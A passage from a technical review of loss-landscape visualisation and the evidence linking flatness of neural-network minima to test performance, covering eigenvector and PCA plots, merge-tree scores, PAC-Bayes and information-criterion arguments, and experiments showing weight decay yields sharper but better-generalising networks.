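To remedy this, they plot the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. The full Hessian of a million-weight network has a trillion entries, but it doesn't have to be computed in full. To multiply it by a vector v, one computes the gradient of the loss, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates again. A standard eigenvalue solver can find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude from such products alone. Subtracting that eigenvalue times v from every product shifts all the eigenvalues, so a second run finds the one at the opposite end of the spectrum.

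Böttcher and Wheeler applied the method to two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| | ResNet-56 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 855,770 | 6,956,298 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5,007.9 | 1,937.5 |
| Most negative eigenvalue | −16.4 | −109.1 |
| Ratio of their sizes | 0.3% | 5.6% |

Both networks appeared to be at a minimum on random planes with filter normalisation, but at a saddle on the eigenvector planes. Moving DenseNet-121's weights about 0.2 along the downward direction cut the training loss more than tenfold, but the test loss at that point was high. The eigenvector plot showed a real feature of the training surface but was a poor guide to performance on new images.

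Eigenvector plots show the directions of extreme curvature, so they reveal little about a typical direction. Böttcher and Wheeler also give the eigenvectors a length of 1 without scaling them to the weights, so rescaling the layers can change how sharp a network looks. This matters more when comparing two networks than when finding a saddle in one.

Li and colleagues had already checked their own plots for hidden saddles. At each point of a plot, they computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the ratio of their sizes. The negative eigenvalues were relatively small in the regions that looked like bowls and large in the jagged regions. For a DenseNet, the size of the most negative eigenvalue stayed below 1% of the largest positive one over a large part of the plot.

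The check shows that the bowls did not hide any downward curvature comparable to the steepest upward curvature. They may still not be minima, because Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 was at a saddle even though its steepest downward curvature was only 0.3% of its steepest upward curvature. This ratio also does not measure how many eigenvalues are negative. It does not measure how sharp the solution is either, because making every curvature 100 times larger would leave the ratio unchanged.

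Li and colleagues also point out that if a plot curves downwards, the full surface does too. Every curvature in a slice is a weighted sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with no negative weights, so it can be negative only if at least one eigenvalue is negative. A plot that curves downwards is therefore stronger evidence about the full surface than one that looks like a bowl.

### The training path

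A random plane shows very little of the training path. On average, it captures 2/D of the squared length of any fixed step, where D is the number of weights. If a network with a million weights has moved a distance of 10, it will appear to have moved about 0.014. Some researchers therefore point one axis from the starting weights to the final ones and choose the other at random. Li and colleagues show that this makes the path look straight, because the random axis captures almost none of the sideways movement.

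PCA planes follow the path much better. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked how much of a path's variation the components would account for if there were no loss surface at all. For a long random walk in many dimensions, they proved that component k accounts for a share of

6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, or about three quarters together. The 40% to 90% that Li and colleagues found for two components is therefore weak evidence that training follows a simple path. In one of the physics-informed networks, the first two components accounted for 95%, which suggests more directed movement than a random walk.

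The shape of the path can also mislead, which is why Chatzimichailidis and colleagues distrusted their spiral. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a random walk traces a smooth, regular curve on any PCA plane, and they found very similar curves in the middle of training for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. ResNet-50's path differed mainly in that its first component accounted for more of the variation, especially near the end, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. The drift is probably real, but the loops and bends may not reflect the loss surface.

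PCA also favours flat directions. On a bowl-shaped loss surface, the slope soon pulls the weights back along the steep directions, while they keep wandering along the shallow ones. After enough steps, the shallow directions account for most of the variation in the weights, so PCA selects them as axes. A basin may therefore look wider on a PCA plane than on other planes.

Finally, some plots draw the training path over loss contours. The contours show the loss on the plane, but the network's actual weights usually lie off the plane, so the plotted path shows only the points on the plane nearest to them. The loss at those points can differ from the loss the network had at the time.

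### Other ways a plot can mislead

Even with a sensible plane, the range and colour scale can hide the surface's structure. Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, plotted a 20-layer ResNet without skip connections, and its complicated surface became visible only after they clipped the outlying losses. A large central area in one colour suggests that a few extreme values are stretching the scale. If two panels have different axes or colour bars, a reader can't compare their basins by eye.

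A single panel for each training method doesn't show how much the result depends on chance. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, call the dependence on random directions a significant limitation and report that existing methods often gave them inconsistent results. They propose a roughness index instead. They add up the rises and falls in the loss along each of many random lines, then divide each total by the length of the line and by the range of the loss. The index measures how much the resulting figure varies between lines.

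Plotting more directions doesn't make up for having only one training run. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) scored the loss surfaces of 20-layer ResNets trained from several random seeds. Without skip connections, the average score was 0.0057 with a spread of 0.0098. Because the spread was larger than the average, a single seed could have given a very misleading impression of how rough those surfaces were.

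Choosing the best-looking plot makes the problem worse. For network A in the example above, a researcher who drew 24 random directions would have about an even chance of finding one in which A looked sharper than B. Readers can't see this selection in the published plot, and their only warning is that the paper omits how many directions the researchers tried or how they chose among them.

Batch normalisation can create a false barrier in a plot of the loss along a line between two networks. If the ends of the curve do not match the networks' reported losses, the stored means and variances probably stayed fixed while the weights changed. Interpolating them along with the weights corrects the ends but not always the middle. Suppose a first-layer neuron produces unrelated signals in the two networks, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Halfway along the line, the neuron's signal has a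 variance of 0.5, but the interpolated estimate is still 1. The layer then passes on a signal that is too weak, which can raise the loss. If recomputing the means and variances at each point shrinks the barrier, the stored estimates caused at least part of it.

Barriers can also appear because two networks keep their neurons in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes the absolute value of its input if the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. If the target is the absolute value, the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 in the middle.

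A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so two separately trained networks are unlikely to share an order. A barrier on the straight line between them means little unless the researchers first matched up the neurons or looked for a path around it. The physics-informed study joined two solutions with a curve and adjusted its middle to keep the loss steady. The straight line crossed a high barrier, but the loss stayed flat along the curve.

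Many plots have a vertical axis labelled "loss" with no indication of whether it was measured on training or test data. A plot of training loss is only indirect evidence for a claim about test loss, and the DenseNet-121 saddle shows how far the two can diverge. Li and colleagues plotted both losses along the line between small-batch and large-batch solutions, so readers can compare them.

The data can also differ between two plots, or between points of the same plot. The physics-informed study tried drawing 100 new random points for each grid position. One of its two loss functions then appeared as pure noise, while the other kept its bowl shape but had a rougher surface. At the solution, the averaged quantity had about 100,000 times more variance for the first loss than for the second. Speckle as fine as the grid suggests resampled data if its pattern changes when the researchers redraw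 the plot. When comparing two networks, a reader can check whether the loss at the centre of each plot matches the reported training loss. If it does not, the plot may use different data or include a weight-decay penalty.

### Summaries of more than two dimensions

Some newer tools measure the shape of a surface instead of relying on visual judgement, and they can handle more than two directions. Most use a merge tree. If water rose slowly over the surface, a pool would form at each local minimum, and neighbouring pools would join when the water reached the saddle between them. The tree records where each pool starts and where it joins another. The persistence of a pool is the height of the saddle above the minimum, so a deep, separate basin has higher persistence than a shallow dent.

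The same procedure works on a grid with any number of axes. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (2024) uses merge trees to draw surfaces that are otherwise hard to picture.

Xie and colleagues used merge trees to analyse two-dimensional slices of loss surfaces. For a 20-layer ResNet with skip connections, the slice had one minimum and no saddles, and the network's average accuracy was 92%. Without skip connections, the slice had more saddles and lower average persistence, and accuracy was 90%. In physics-informed networks, the number of saddles and the average persistence both rose as the problem became harder and the error grew. Lower persistence therefore went with worse performance in the ResNet but better performance in the physics-informed networks.

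Landscaper, Chen and colleagues' software package, usually uses between two and five Hessian eigenvectors as axes. It computes the loss on a grid, builds the merge tree and reduces it to a score, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD):

SMAD = average over all minima of (p/R) × (w/N)

Here p is the persistence of a minimum, R the range of losses on the grid, w the number of grid points in the basin and N the number in the whole grid. Suppose the losses on a surface range from 0 to 10, and it has two minima, with losses of 0 and 2. Their basins meet at a saddle with a loss of 3 and cover 60% and 40% of the grid. The minima have persistences of 3 and 1, so the score is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4)/2, or 0.11.

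Chen and colleagues take a low SMAD score to mean that the surface is smooth, but adding many tiny dents to a surface can lower the score, because SMAD is an average over minima.

Extra dimensions sometimes change what a plot shows. For one network that predicts the outcome of chemical reactions, basins that looked separate in three dimensions were part of a single valley in five. For another, whose first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, the added directions made almost no difference. Each new direction requires much more computation, since a grid with 11 points per axis needs 121 losses in two dimensions and 161,051 in five. Five directions are still very few for a large network, and a barrier that remains in five dimensions might disappear in six.

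SMAD and curvature can also move in opposite directions. In one BERT language model, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 between training steps 20,000 and 40,000, while the trace of the Hessian grew tenfold.

The evidence that SMAD tracks test performance is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one designed to underfit, one to fit well and one to overfit.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | SMAD |
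|---|---|---|---|
| Underfit | 54.8% | 48.9% | 0.234 |
| Well fit | 98.6% | 87.9% | 0.130 |
| Overfit | 100% | 55.3% | 0.294 |

The best network has the lowest score, but the underfit network scores lower than the overfit one despite having worse test accuracy. The three networks also differed in number of training images, training length, dropout, weight decay and data augmentation, so the comparison cannot show what any one regulariser did.

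In a second test, Chen and colleagues compared two architectures, SchNet and DimeNet++, on ten molecular properties. SMAD did not correlate significantly with the differences in their performance. The differences in the trace of the Hessian correlated with them at −0.77 (rank correlation), which Chen and colleagues take to mean that flatter networks were more accurate. Their table indicates the opposite. Subtracting DimeNet++'s figures from SchNet's for each property reproduces the −0.77, and the minus sign then means that a larger trace went with a smaller error. The errors for different properties are also in different units, so their ranking is hard to interpret. Half of the twenty traces were negative, so those networks were not at minima, and a plot along random directions would on average show them at the top of a dome.

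The strongest result comes from six versions of a network that predicts which product a catalyst will favour. Chen and colleagues computed SMAD on test data from the chemical literature, and it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error on a separate set of experiments. Adding SMAD to a model that predicted the experimental error from the literature error reduced that model's error from 0.135 to 0.020. But they compared only six networks, and the ordinary test error on the literature data does nearly as well. By the figures in their table, its rank correlation with the experimental error is 0.90, and computing it requires no loss surface.

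## Theoretical arguments linking flatness to test loss

Knowing the full training surface would help in judging test loss only if its curvature affected the loss on examples outside the training set. The most familiar argument for such an effect is based on modelling the test surface as a shifted copy of the training surface.

### The shift argument

Suppose the training loss near a minimum is a parabola with curvature h. The test loss has the same shape, but its minimum lies a distance s away. At the trained weights, the test loss then exceeds its own minimum by

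hs²/2

With a shift of 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01 and a curvature of 200 raises it by 1.0. In a network with many weights, the increase is sᵀHs/2, where s is the shift and H is the Hessian, so only the curvature in the direction of the shift matters.

The argument assumes that the shift is the same size at flat and sharp minima. It also assumes that the nearest test minima are equally deep, because hs²/2 measures only how far the test loss is above the nearest test minimum. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nothing justifies assuming a sideways shift. If the test surface is instead the training surface plus some perturbation, a flat minimum can have the larger generalisation gap.

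The simplest such perturbation adds a constant slope g, so that the test loss equals the training loss plus g times the displacement from the trained weights. The test minimum then lies a distance g/h from the trained weights, where the test loss exceeds its minimum by g²/(2h).

| | Curvature 2 | Curvature 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess test loss, if the shift is always 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Excess test loss, if the slope is always 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

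The two rows use the same parabolas but lead to opposite conclusions. A given slope moves the bottom of a steep parabola less than the bottom of a shallow one, and the excess is also smaller. The shift argument therefore depends on how s changes with curvature, which cannot be determined from the training surface alone.

### Curvature and gradient noise

Classical statistics gives one answer. A training set is a sample, so at any fixed weights its gradient differs from the gradient over all data by sampling error. Let C be the average squared gradient of a single example at the solution. With N training examples, the squared slope g² averages C/N, and the expected excess is C/(2hN). The training loss is also too optimistic by the same amount, because training chose weights that suit its particular sample. Together these make a generalisation gap of C/(hN). For many weights, C becomes a matrix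 of products of gradients, and the gap is

Tr(H⁻¹C)/N

This is the correction term of the 1976 Takeuchi information criterion, which Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) applied to neural networks in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*. The term depends on the inverse of the curvature, so if the gradient noise stayed fixed, sharper minima would have smaller gaps between training and test loss.

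In practice the noise changes during training. Thomas and colleagues found that H and C start out unrelated but soon become closely aligned, although C is larger. If C were exactly α times H, the amount of curvature would cancel out and the formula would reduce to kα/N, where k is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. When the network's probabilities match the true ones, α is 1 and the gap is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, which is the older Akaike criterion.

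They tested the criterion on five small models, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, using images from three datasets shrunk to 7 by 7 greyscale pixels. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training images. The criterion matched the generalisation gap closely, while the trace of the Hessian correlated with it much more weakly. But they computed both matrices on test data. A network that is confidently wrong on test images has large gradients on them, so C partly reflects the test loss it is supposed to explain. They also had to discard the smallest eigenvalues of H before inverting it.

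In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) estimated the criterion for more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, the largest with about 134 million weights. The criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap close to the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model of its weights. There the minimum is unique and the sampling error in the weights is roughly normal, as the derivation requires. Outside that regime the correlation disappeared, which limits the criterion's use for networks that learn new features during training. The criterion still shows why curvature alone is an incomplete measure, since a steep direction may do no harm if it has little gradient noise, and a flat one may do harm if it has a lot.

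### Asymmetric valleys

Even if the test surface is a shifted copy of the training surface, the training minimum may not be the point with the lowest expected test loss. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, studied minima where the loss rises quickly on one side and slowly on the other. Suppose it rises by 10 per unit of distance to the left and by 1 to the right, and the test surface is equally likely to shift one unit either way. At the training minimum, the expected test loss is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. One unit to the right, it is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, although the training loss there is 1 instead of 0. He, Huang and Yuan proved a general version of this result for several asymmetric directions.

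They tested three deep image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), with five runs each, and found asymmetric directions around every solution. These directions were random but had only positive entries. Random directions with entries of both signs were usually symmetric. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) later reported that the flat side tends to lie in directions whose signs agree with those of the trained weights. Moving that way makes the weights larger, so part of the asymmetry may be another effect of scale.

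He and colleagues checked the shift assumption by plotting training and test loss along one direction for a 110-layer ResNet. Sliding the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest difference between the curves from 0.223 to 0.0335, and other directions and models gave similar results. This is the most direct support for the shift argument, but it is limited because they had first removed the vertical difference between the curves, which is also part of the generalisation gap, and they chose the shift that fitted best. A good fit in one direction also does not show that flat and sharp minima shift equally far.

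Averaging the weights during training tends to produce a solution on the flat side of a valley, because gradient descent moves slowly there and so takes more steps on that side. On CIFAR-100, training further from the averaged weights raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy by 0.65, 4.13 and 0.83 percentage points on the three networks. No barrier separated the two solutions on the line between them, yet the averaged solution looked wider when plotted along random directions. A solution that looks wider in a plot may therefore be at a different position in the same valley.

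### Description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument does not depend on the shift. If the loss may rise by at most ε, a weight with curvature h can move up to √(2ε/h) in either direction. If the curvature is 100 times larger, that interval is ten times narrower, and specifying the weight takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits.

The step from short descriptions to good test results has a standard proof. Suppose someone fixes a code before seeing the data, and the trained network takes K bits in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ, its test error exceeds its training error by no more than

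√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

The guarantee is weak for large networks. With 50,000 training examples and a million one-bit weights, it allows training and test error rates to differ by about 2.6, but error rates can't differ by more than 1.

The argument also supports a different measure of flatness from the usual ones, because the total number of bits depends on the product of the interval widths for all the weights. In the two-weight network ab, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes the interval for a ten times wider and the interval for b ten times narrower. If the code covers the same range for every weight, the total number of bits stays the same, but the trace rises from 4 to 200.02. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that flatness alone doesn't guarantee a short description,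 and said that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory gives bounds that explicitly include sharpness. They apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. The bounds compare a prior distribution over weights, fixed before anyone sees the training data, with a posterior distribution, which can depend on the data and is usually a cloud of noise around the trained weights. Huang and Deng explain that the cloud around a flat minimum can be large without raising the training loss much, and that a large cloud tends to differ less from the prior.

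Let both distributions be normal with standard deviation σ, the prior centred on the starting weights θ₀ and the posterior on the trained weights θ. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average test loss of the noisy network is at most its average training loss plus

√((‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

For small σ, the noise raises the training loss by about σ²T/2, where T is the trace of the Hessian. A larger σ makes this increase bigger but the square root smaller. The table shows three invented networks, with 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

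| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting weights | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Noise, σ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Rise in training loss from the noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Square-root term | 2.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

B has a much smaller bound than A because it is flatter. C is as sharp as A but has the same bound as B, because training moved its weights a tenth as far. Flatness therefore implies a smaller bound only among networks whose weights moved equally far during training. A's bound is also uninformative, because it is at least 1 and the loss can't exceed 1.

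Searching for a good σ loosens the bound only slightly. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes a search over fewer than 20,000 preset values, which multiplies the number inside the logarithm by 20,000 and so adds only about 10 to the logarithm. The paper also lists 1/σ² by itself as a measure of flatness. This measure leaves out the distance, so it is no longer a bound, and it gives A and C the same score although their square-root terms differ by a factor of ten.

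Even a complete bound may rank networks incorrectly. If two networks have test losses of 0.1 and 0.3, bounds of 0.9 and 0.5 would both hold but would rank the networks in the wrong order. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way, as a real case. A larger VC dimension makes the classical bounds worse, but in practice it usually goes with better test results.

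*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures sharpness as curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to its weights. It derives a bound that rises with this sharpness and concludes from it that flatter minima generalise better. That conclusion would need evidence that actual test loss rises with sharpness too. The bound also weakens as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue falls, and Naganuma and colleagues note that in deep networks this matrix is generally degenerate, meaning that some eigenvalues are zero.

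### When the flattest solutions fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked a narrower question that needs no bound. Among networks that fit the training data perfectly, do the flattest all do well on new data? Each input in their task is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and use squared error. For a network f that fits all n examples, the trace of the Hessian is

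(2/n) × Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The sum covers only the training inputs, so it places no direct limit on what the network does elsewhere.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitably complete training sets | Yes |
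| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input. Without one, a hidden neuron that doesn't respond to an input x will respond to −x, unless its total input is exactly zero. It therefore responds to about half of all inputs and can't respond to only one example. Wen and colleagues proved that, if the number of training examples n is at least of order d log d, where d is the input dimension, every flattest solution for this kind of bias-free network has a small test loss, at most d/n up to logarithmic factors.

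A neuron with a bias can respond to one training example and no other. A network with one such neuron per example fits the training set and outputs zero for everything else. With d = 30 input variables and 100 training examples, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another network, with four active neurons, computes the product correctly on all of them. Both networks have a trace of 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3, the lowest any solution can have, so even an exact measurement of the trace would not tell them apart.

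Wen and colleagues then trained such networks with 30 inputs and 100 examples. When the networks had biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but did much worse on new data. With layer normalisation, which here divides the hidden layer's outputs by their overall length, SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly, even though solutions of minimal sharpness that only memorised the examples still existed. Something besides low sharpness must have led SAM to the solution that generalised, and Wen and colleagues don't identify it.

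Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, defend a version of the hypothesis. They consider two-layer networks without biases, with as many training examples as input dimensions. The inputs are normally distributed, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. For ReLUs, they report that a class of poorly generalising solutions has a trace at least about √n times the minimum, so rescaling the layers cannot make these solutions the flattest. They also report that every solution whose trace is close to the minimum generalises when there is little label noise and the network can represent the labels well.

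They attribute the disagreement with Wen and colleagues to the inputs. The memorising network requires every training input to be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them all, and they consider this unlikely for normally distributed inputs. That explanation appears to be wrong, because d normally distributed points in d dimensions are all corners with probability 1. These points are also linearly independent, so each example could have its own neuron even without biases, and the resulting network would reach the lowest possible trace. The positive result probably needs a further condition that excludes such networks. Wen and colleagues' theorem for networks without biases avoids this problem by requiring more examples than dimensions.

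### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

The next difficulty does not depend on rescaling symmetry. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a diagonal linear network, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs and stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. At zero loss, the curvature is then proportional to vᵢ² along uᵢ and to uᵢ² along vᵢ.

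They choose a scaling that multiplies the first curvature by |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| and the second by |vᵢ|/|uᵢ|. Both become |uᵢvᵢ|, which is |βᵢ|. Average-case adaptive sharpness is half the sum of these curvatures:

|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|

This is the ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients. Worst-case adaptive sharpness is the maximum norm, which is the largest |βᵢ|. If each weight is instead scaled by its own size, as in the element-wise measure, both results involve squared coefficients.

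| Adaptive sharpness | β = (4, 0, 0, 0) | β = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average case, chosen scaling | 4 | 6 |
| Worst case, chosen scaling | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average case, element-wise scaling | 16 | 9 |
| Worst case, element-wise scaling | 16 | 2.25 |

None of the four measures changes when u grows and v shrinks to compensate. Yet with the chosen scaling, the first solution is flatter on average but sharper in the worst case. With element-wise scaling, it is sharper both on average and in the worst case.

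The more useful ranking depends on how the data arose. If only a few inputs affect the answer, most of the true coefficients are zero, and a small ℓ₁ norm is a good sign because it favours sparse solutions. If all the inputs matter about equally, a small maximum norm is the better guide. A researcher can't tell which situation applies from the loss surface alone and would have to know something about the data.

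The formulas are idealised, because with exactly uncorrelated and equally scaled inputs, only one β can have zero loss, so the two solutions in the table could not both fit the same data. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 of these networks on a problem with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero. The average-case measure, with the scaling that theory had identified as right, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, which was better than the ordinary trace but still imperfect. Average-case and worst-case sharpness sometimes moved in opposite directions.

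### Does gradient descent prefer flat solutions?

The hypothesis also holds that training tends to end in flat regions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved this question exactly for a multi-layer linear network with noisy labels. At small learning rates η, stochastic gradient descent approximately minimises the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among solutions with equal loss, it therefore selects those where the gradient varies least between batches.

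The solution with the least variation is also the flattest only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. Otherwise, training can make the solution less sensitive in the noisy outputs but sharper overall. In the simplest case, with two outputs and many layers, let σ be the ratio of the two noise standard deviations. Their formula then implies a final trace of about (1 + σ)²/(4σ) times the smallest possible one. This factor is 1 for equal noise, about 3 when one output is ten times noisier than the other, and about 25 when it is a hundred times noisier.

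Xu and colleagues also found that unequal noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers. In the linear model, switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. Their theory covers only small learning rates. In it, flat and sharp solutions have the same test loss if the training inputs span the input space, because every solution then computes the same function.

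Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, used full-batch gradient descent with the largest steps that still allowed it to converge. With squared error and K classes, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can't fall below 2/K. Some runs reached this lower bound early, at saddle points where the networks had learned little, and stayed there for many iterations. Limiting the step size kept the runs in slightly sharper regions, where the networks fitted the training data and did better on test images. Flatness is therefore informative only when the networks being compared have fitted the data about equally well.

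### Flatness scores that change while the predictions do not

Some flatness scores depend on more than the network's function, even after a correction for the scale of the layers. Relative Flatness combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights, and a higher value means a sharper solution. Because the exact quantity is expensive, researchers often use an upper bound:

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

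Here W holds the last layer's weights, h is its input and p is the list of predicted probabilities.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make this bound arbitrarily large. Take three classes and a single input feature, with weights 1, 0 and −1. Their squares add up to 2. Adding 10 to each gives 11, 10 and 9, whose squares add up to 302, so the score rises 151-fold while every prediction stays the same. A common convention sets one class's weights to zero by subtracting them from all the others. Depending on which class is chosen, the sum of squares becomes 5, 2 or 5, which is twice the original on average. Opazo proves that the average is twice the original for any number of classes.

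Subtracting the average of the class weights before computing the score removes this ambiguity. In five image classifiers that Opazo trained normally, the uncorrected score started only 10% to 12% too high, and weight decay brought it towards the corrected value. This small distortion favours the regularised network, because weight decay can lower the score by shrinking a part of the weights that doesn't affect predictions. The corrected score can still be a loose bound. In small transformers trained on modular addition, it was more than 100 times the exact Relative Flatness.

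## Regularised and unregularised networks compared under matched training

Theory does not settle how a regulariser changes the loss surface, so researchers train the same architecture on the same data with and without the regulariser and compare the sharpness of the two solutions. In the comparisons below, the regularised network usually measures as sharper, and it often does better on new data as well. The unregularised network measures as flatter partly because cross-entropy becomes flatter as a classifier grows more confident, whether or not its predictions improve.

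### Confidence and curvature

Suppose a classifier with two classes has a single weight, and the input is 1. Its margin z is the raw output for the right class minus the raw output for the wrong one. Here the margin equals the weight, and cross-entropy becomes

ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z))

The probability of the right answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the curvature along the weight is p(1 − p). The table compares a weight of 2 with a weight of 10.

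| | z = 2 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a correctly classified example | 0.127 | 0.000045 |
| Curvature | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
| Curvature times squared weight | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Loss on an example misclassified by the same margin | 2.13 | 10.00 |
| Test loss if 10% of test examples are misclassified | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The larger weight makes the training surface more than 2,000 times flatter and triples the test loss, without changing any predictions. Scaling the curvature by the squared weight, as adaptive sharpness does, still leaves the confident classifier looking more than 90 times flatter. At large margins z, the loss and the curvature both shrink like e^(−z), while the squared weight grows only like z². The scaled curvature peaks at a margin of about 2.4 and then falls, so this correction cannot remove the flattening in a network that already fits its training data confidently.

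*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes that cross-entropy pushes the predictions of real networks towards extreme probabilities, and that controlling the growth of the margins tends to improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Weight decay can limit the margins. An unregularised network can therefore look flatter than a regularised one and have a worse test loss, even if both make the same mistakes.

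Temperature scaling can show how much of the difference in test loss between two networks comes from confidence. The researcher multiplies each trained network's raw outputs by the constant that minimises its loss on held-out examples. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that at the best constant, the actual loss equals the loss expected under the network's own probabilities. Both classifiers in the table reach that point at a margin of 2.2, with a test loss of 0.325, so the whole difference between losses of 0.33 and 1.00 came from confidence. If a regularised network still has the lower test loss after temperature scaling of both networks, the regulariser must have done more than limit the size of its outputs.

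Logit normalisation removes the effect of overall confidence from the sharpness measure instead. For an example x and K classes, it replaces each raw output fₖ(x) with

fₖ(x) / s(x), where s(x) = √((1/K) Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − f̄(x))²)

and f̄(x) is the average output. Multiplying the last layer by a positive constant multiplies the numerator and s(x) equally, so the measured sharpness stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that this can make networks with different training losses easier to compare.

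But the normalised loss has a different surface from the loss minimised in training. With two classes, every correctly classified example has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, however close it was to the boundary, so a small change in the weights affects the loss only if it changes a prediction. With ten classes, the normalised loss can't fall below 0.28. A network close to a minimum of the ordinary loss may not be close to a minimum of the normalised loss.

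### Weight decay and the Hessian

*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) extended the argument about confidence to deep networks. When the training loss is low, cross-entropy is approximately a sum of exponentials, one for each wrong class, whose exponent is that class's output minus the correct class's output. Differentiating twice multiplies these exponentials by polynomials in the weights, but as the weights grow, the exponentials shrink faster than any polynomial grows. Large weights and a low loss should therefore go with a small Hessian, and weight decay, which keeps weights small, should make solutions sharper.

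The cleanest test is logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The model has 7,850 weights and no hidden layers, so one layer cannot be rescaled against another, and its loss surface has a single basin.

| Weight decay | None | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 93.48% | 94.00% | 94.08% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 12.26 | 14.17 | 15.84 |
| Mean eigenvalue | 0.0132 | 0.0153 | 0.0171 |

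Sharpness rose by about 30% as accuracy improved. The weight-decay penalty would add at most 0.0005 to each eigenvalue if the measured loss included it, so it can't explain the increase. The accuracy gain was small, however, at 30 of the 5,000 validation images between no weight decay and the strongest setting, and four between the second-strongest setting and the strongest.

Granziol found larger differences in deep networks trained on CIFAR-100. PreResNet-164, a residual network with 1.7 million weights, reached a validation accuracy of 77.36% with weight decay and 73.12% without it, and its training accuracy was at least 99.89% in both cases. Weight decay raised the accuracy of WideResNet-28×10, which has 36.5 million weights, by more than five percentage points and lowered its test loss. For both architectures, the regularised network was sharper than the unregularised one.

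| Network | Reported Frobenius norm, no weight decay | With weight decay | Square root of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-164 | 0.00005 | 0.003 | 8 |
| WideResNet, training mode | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 |
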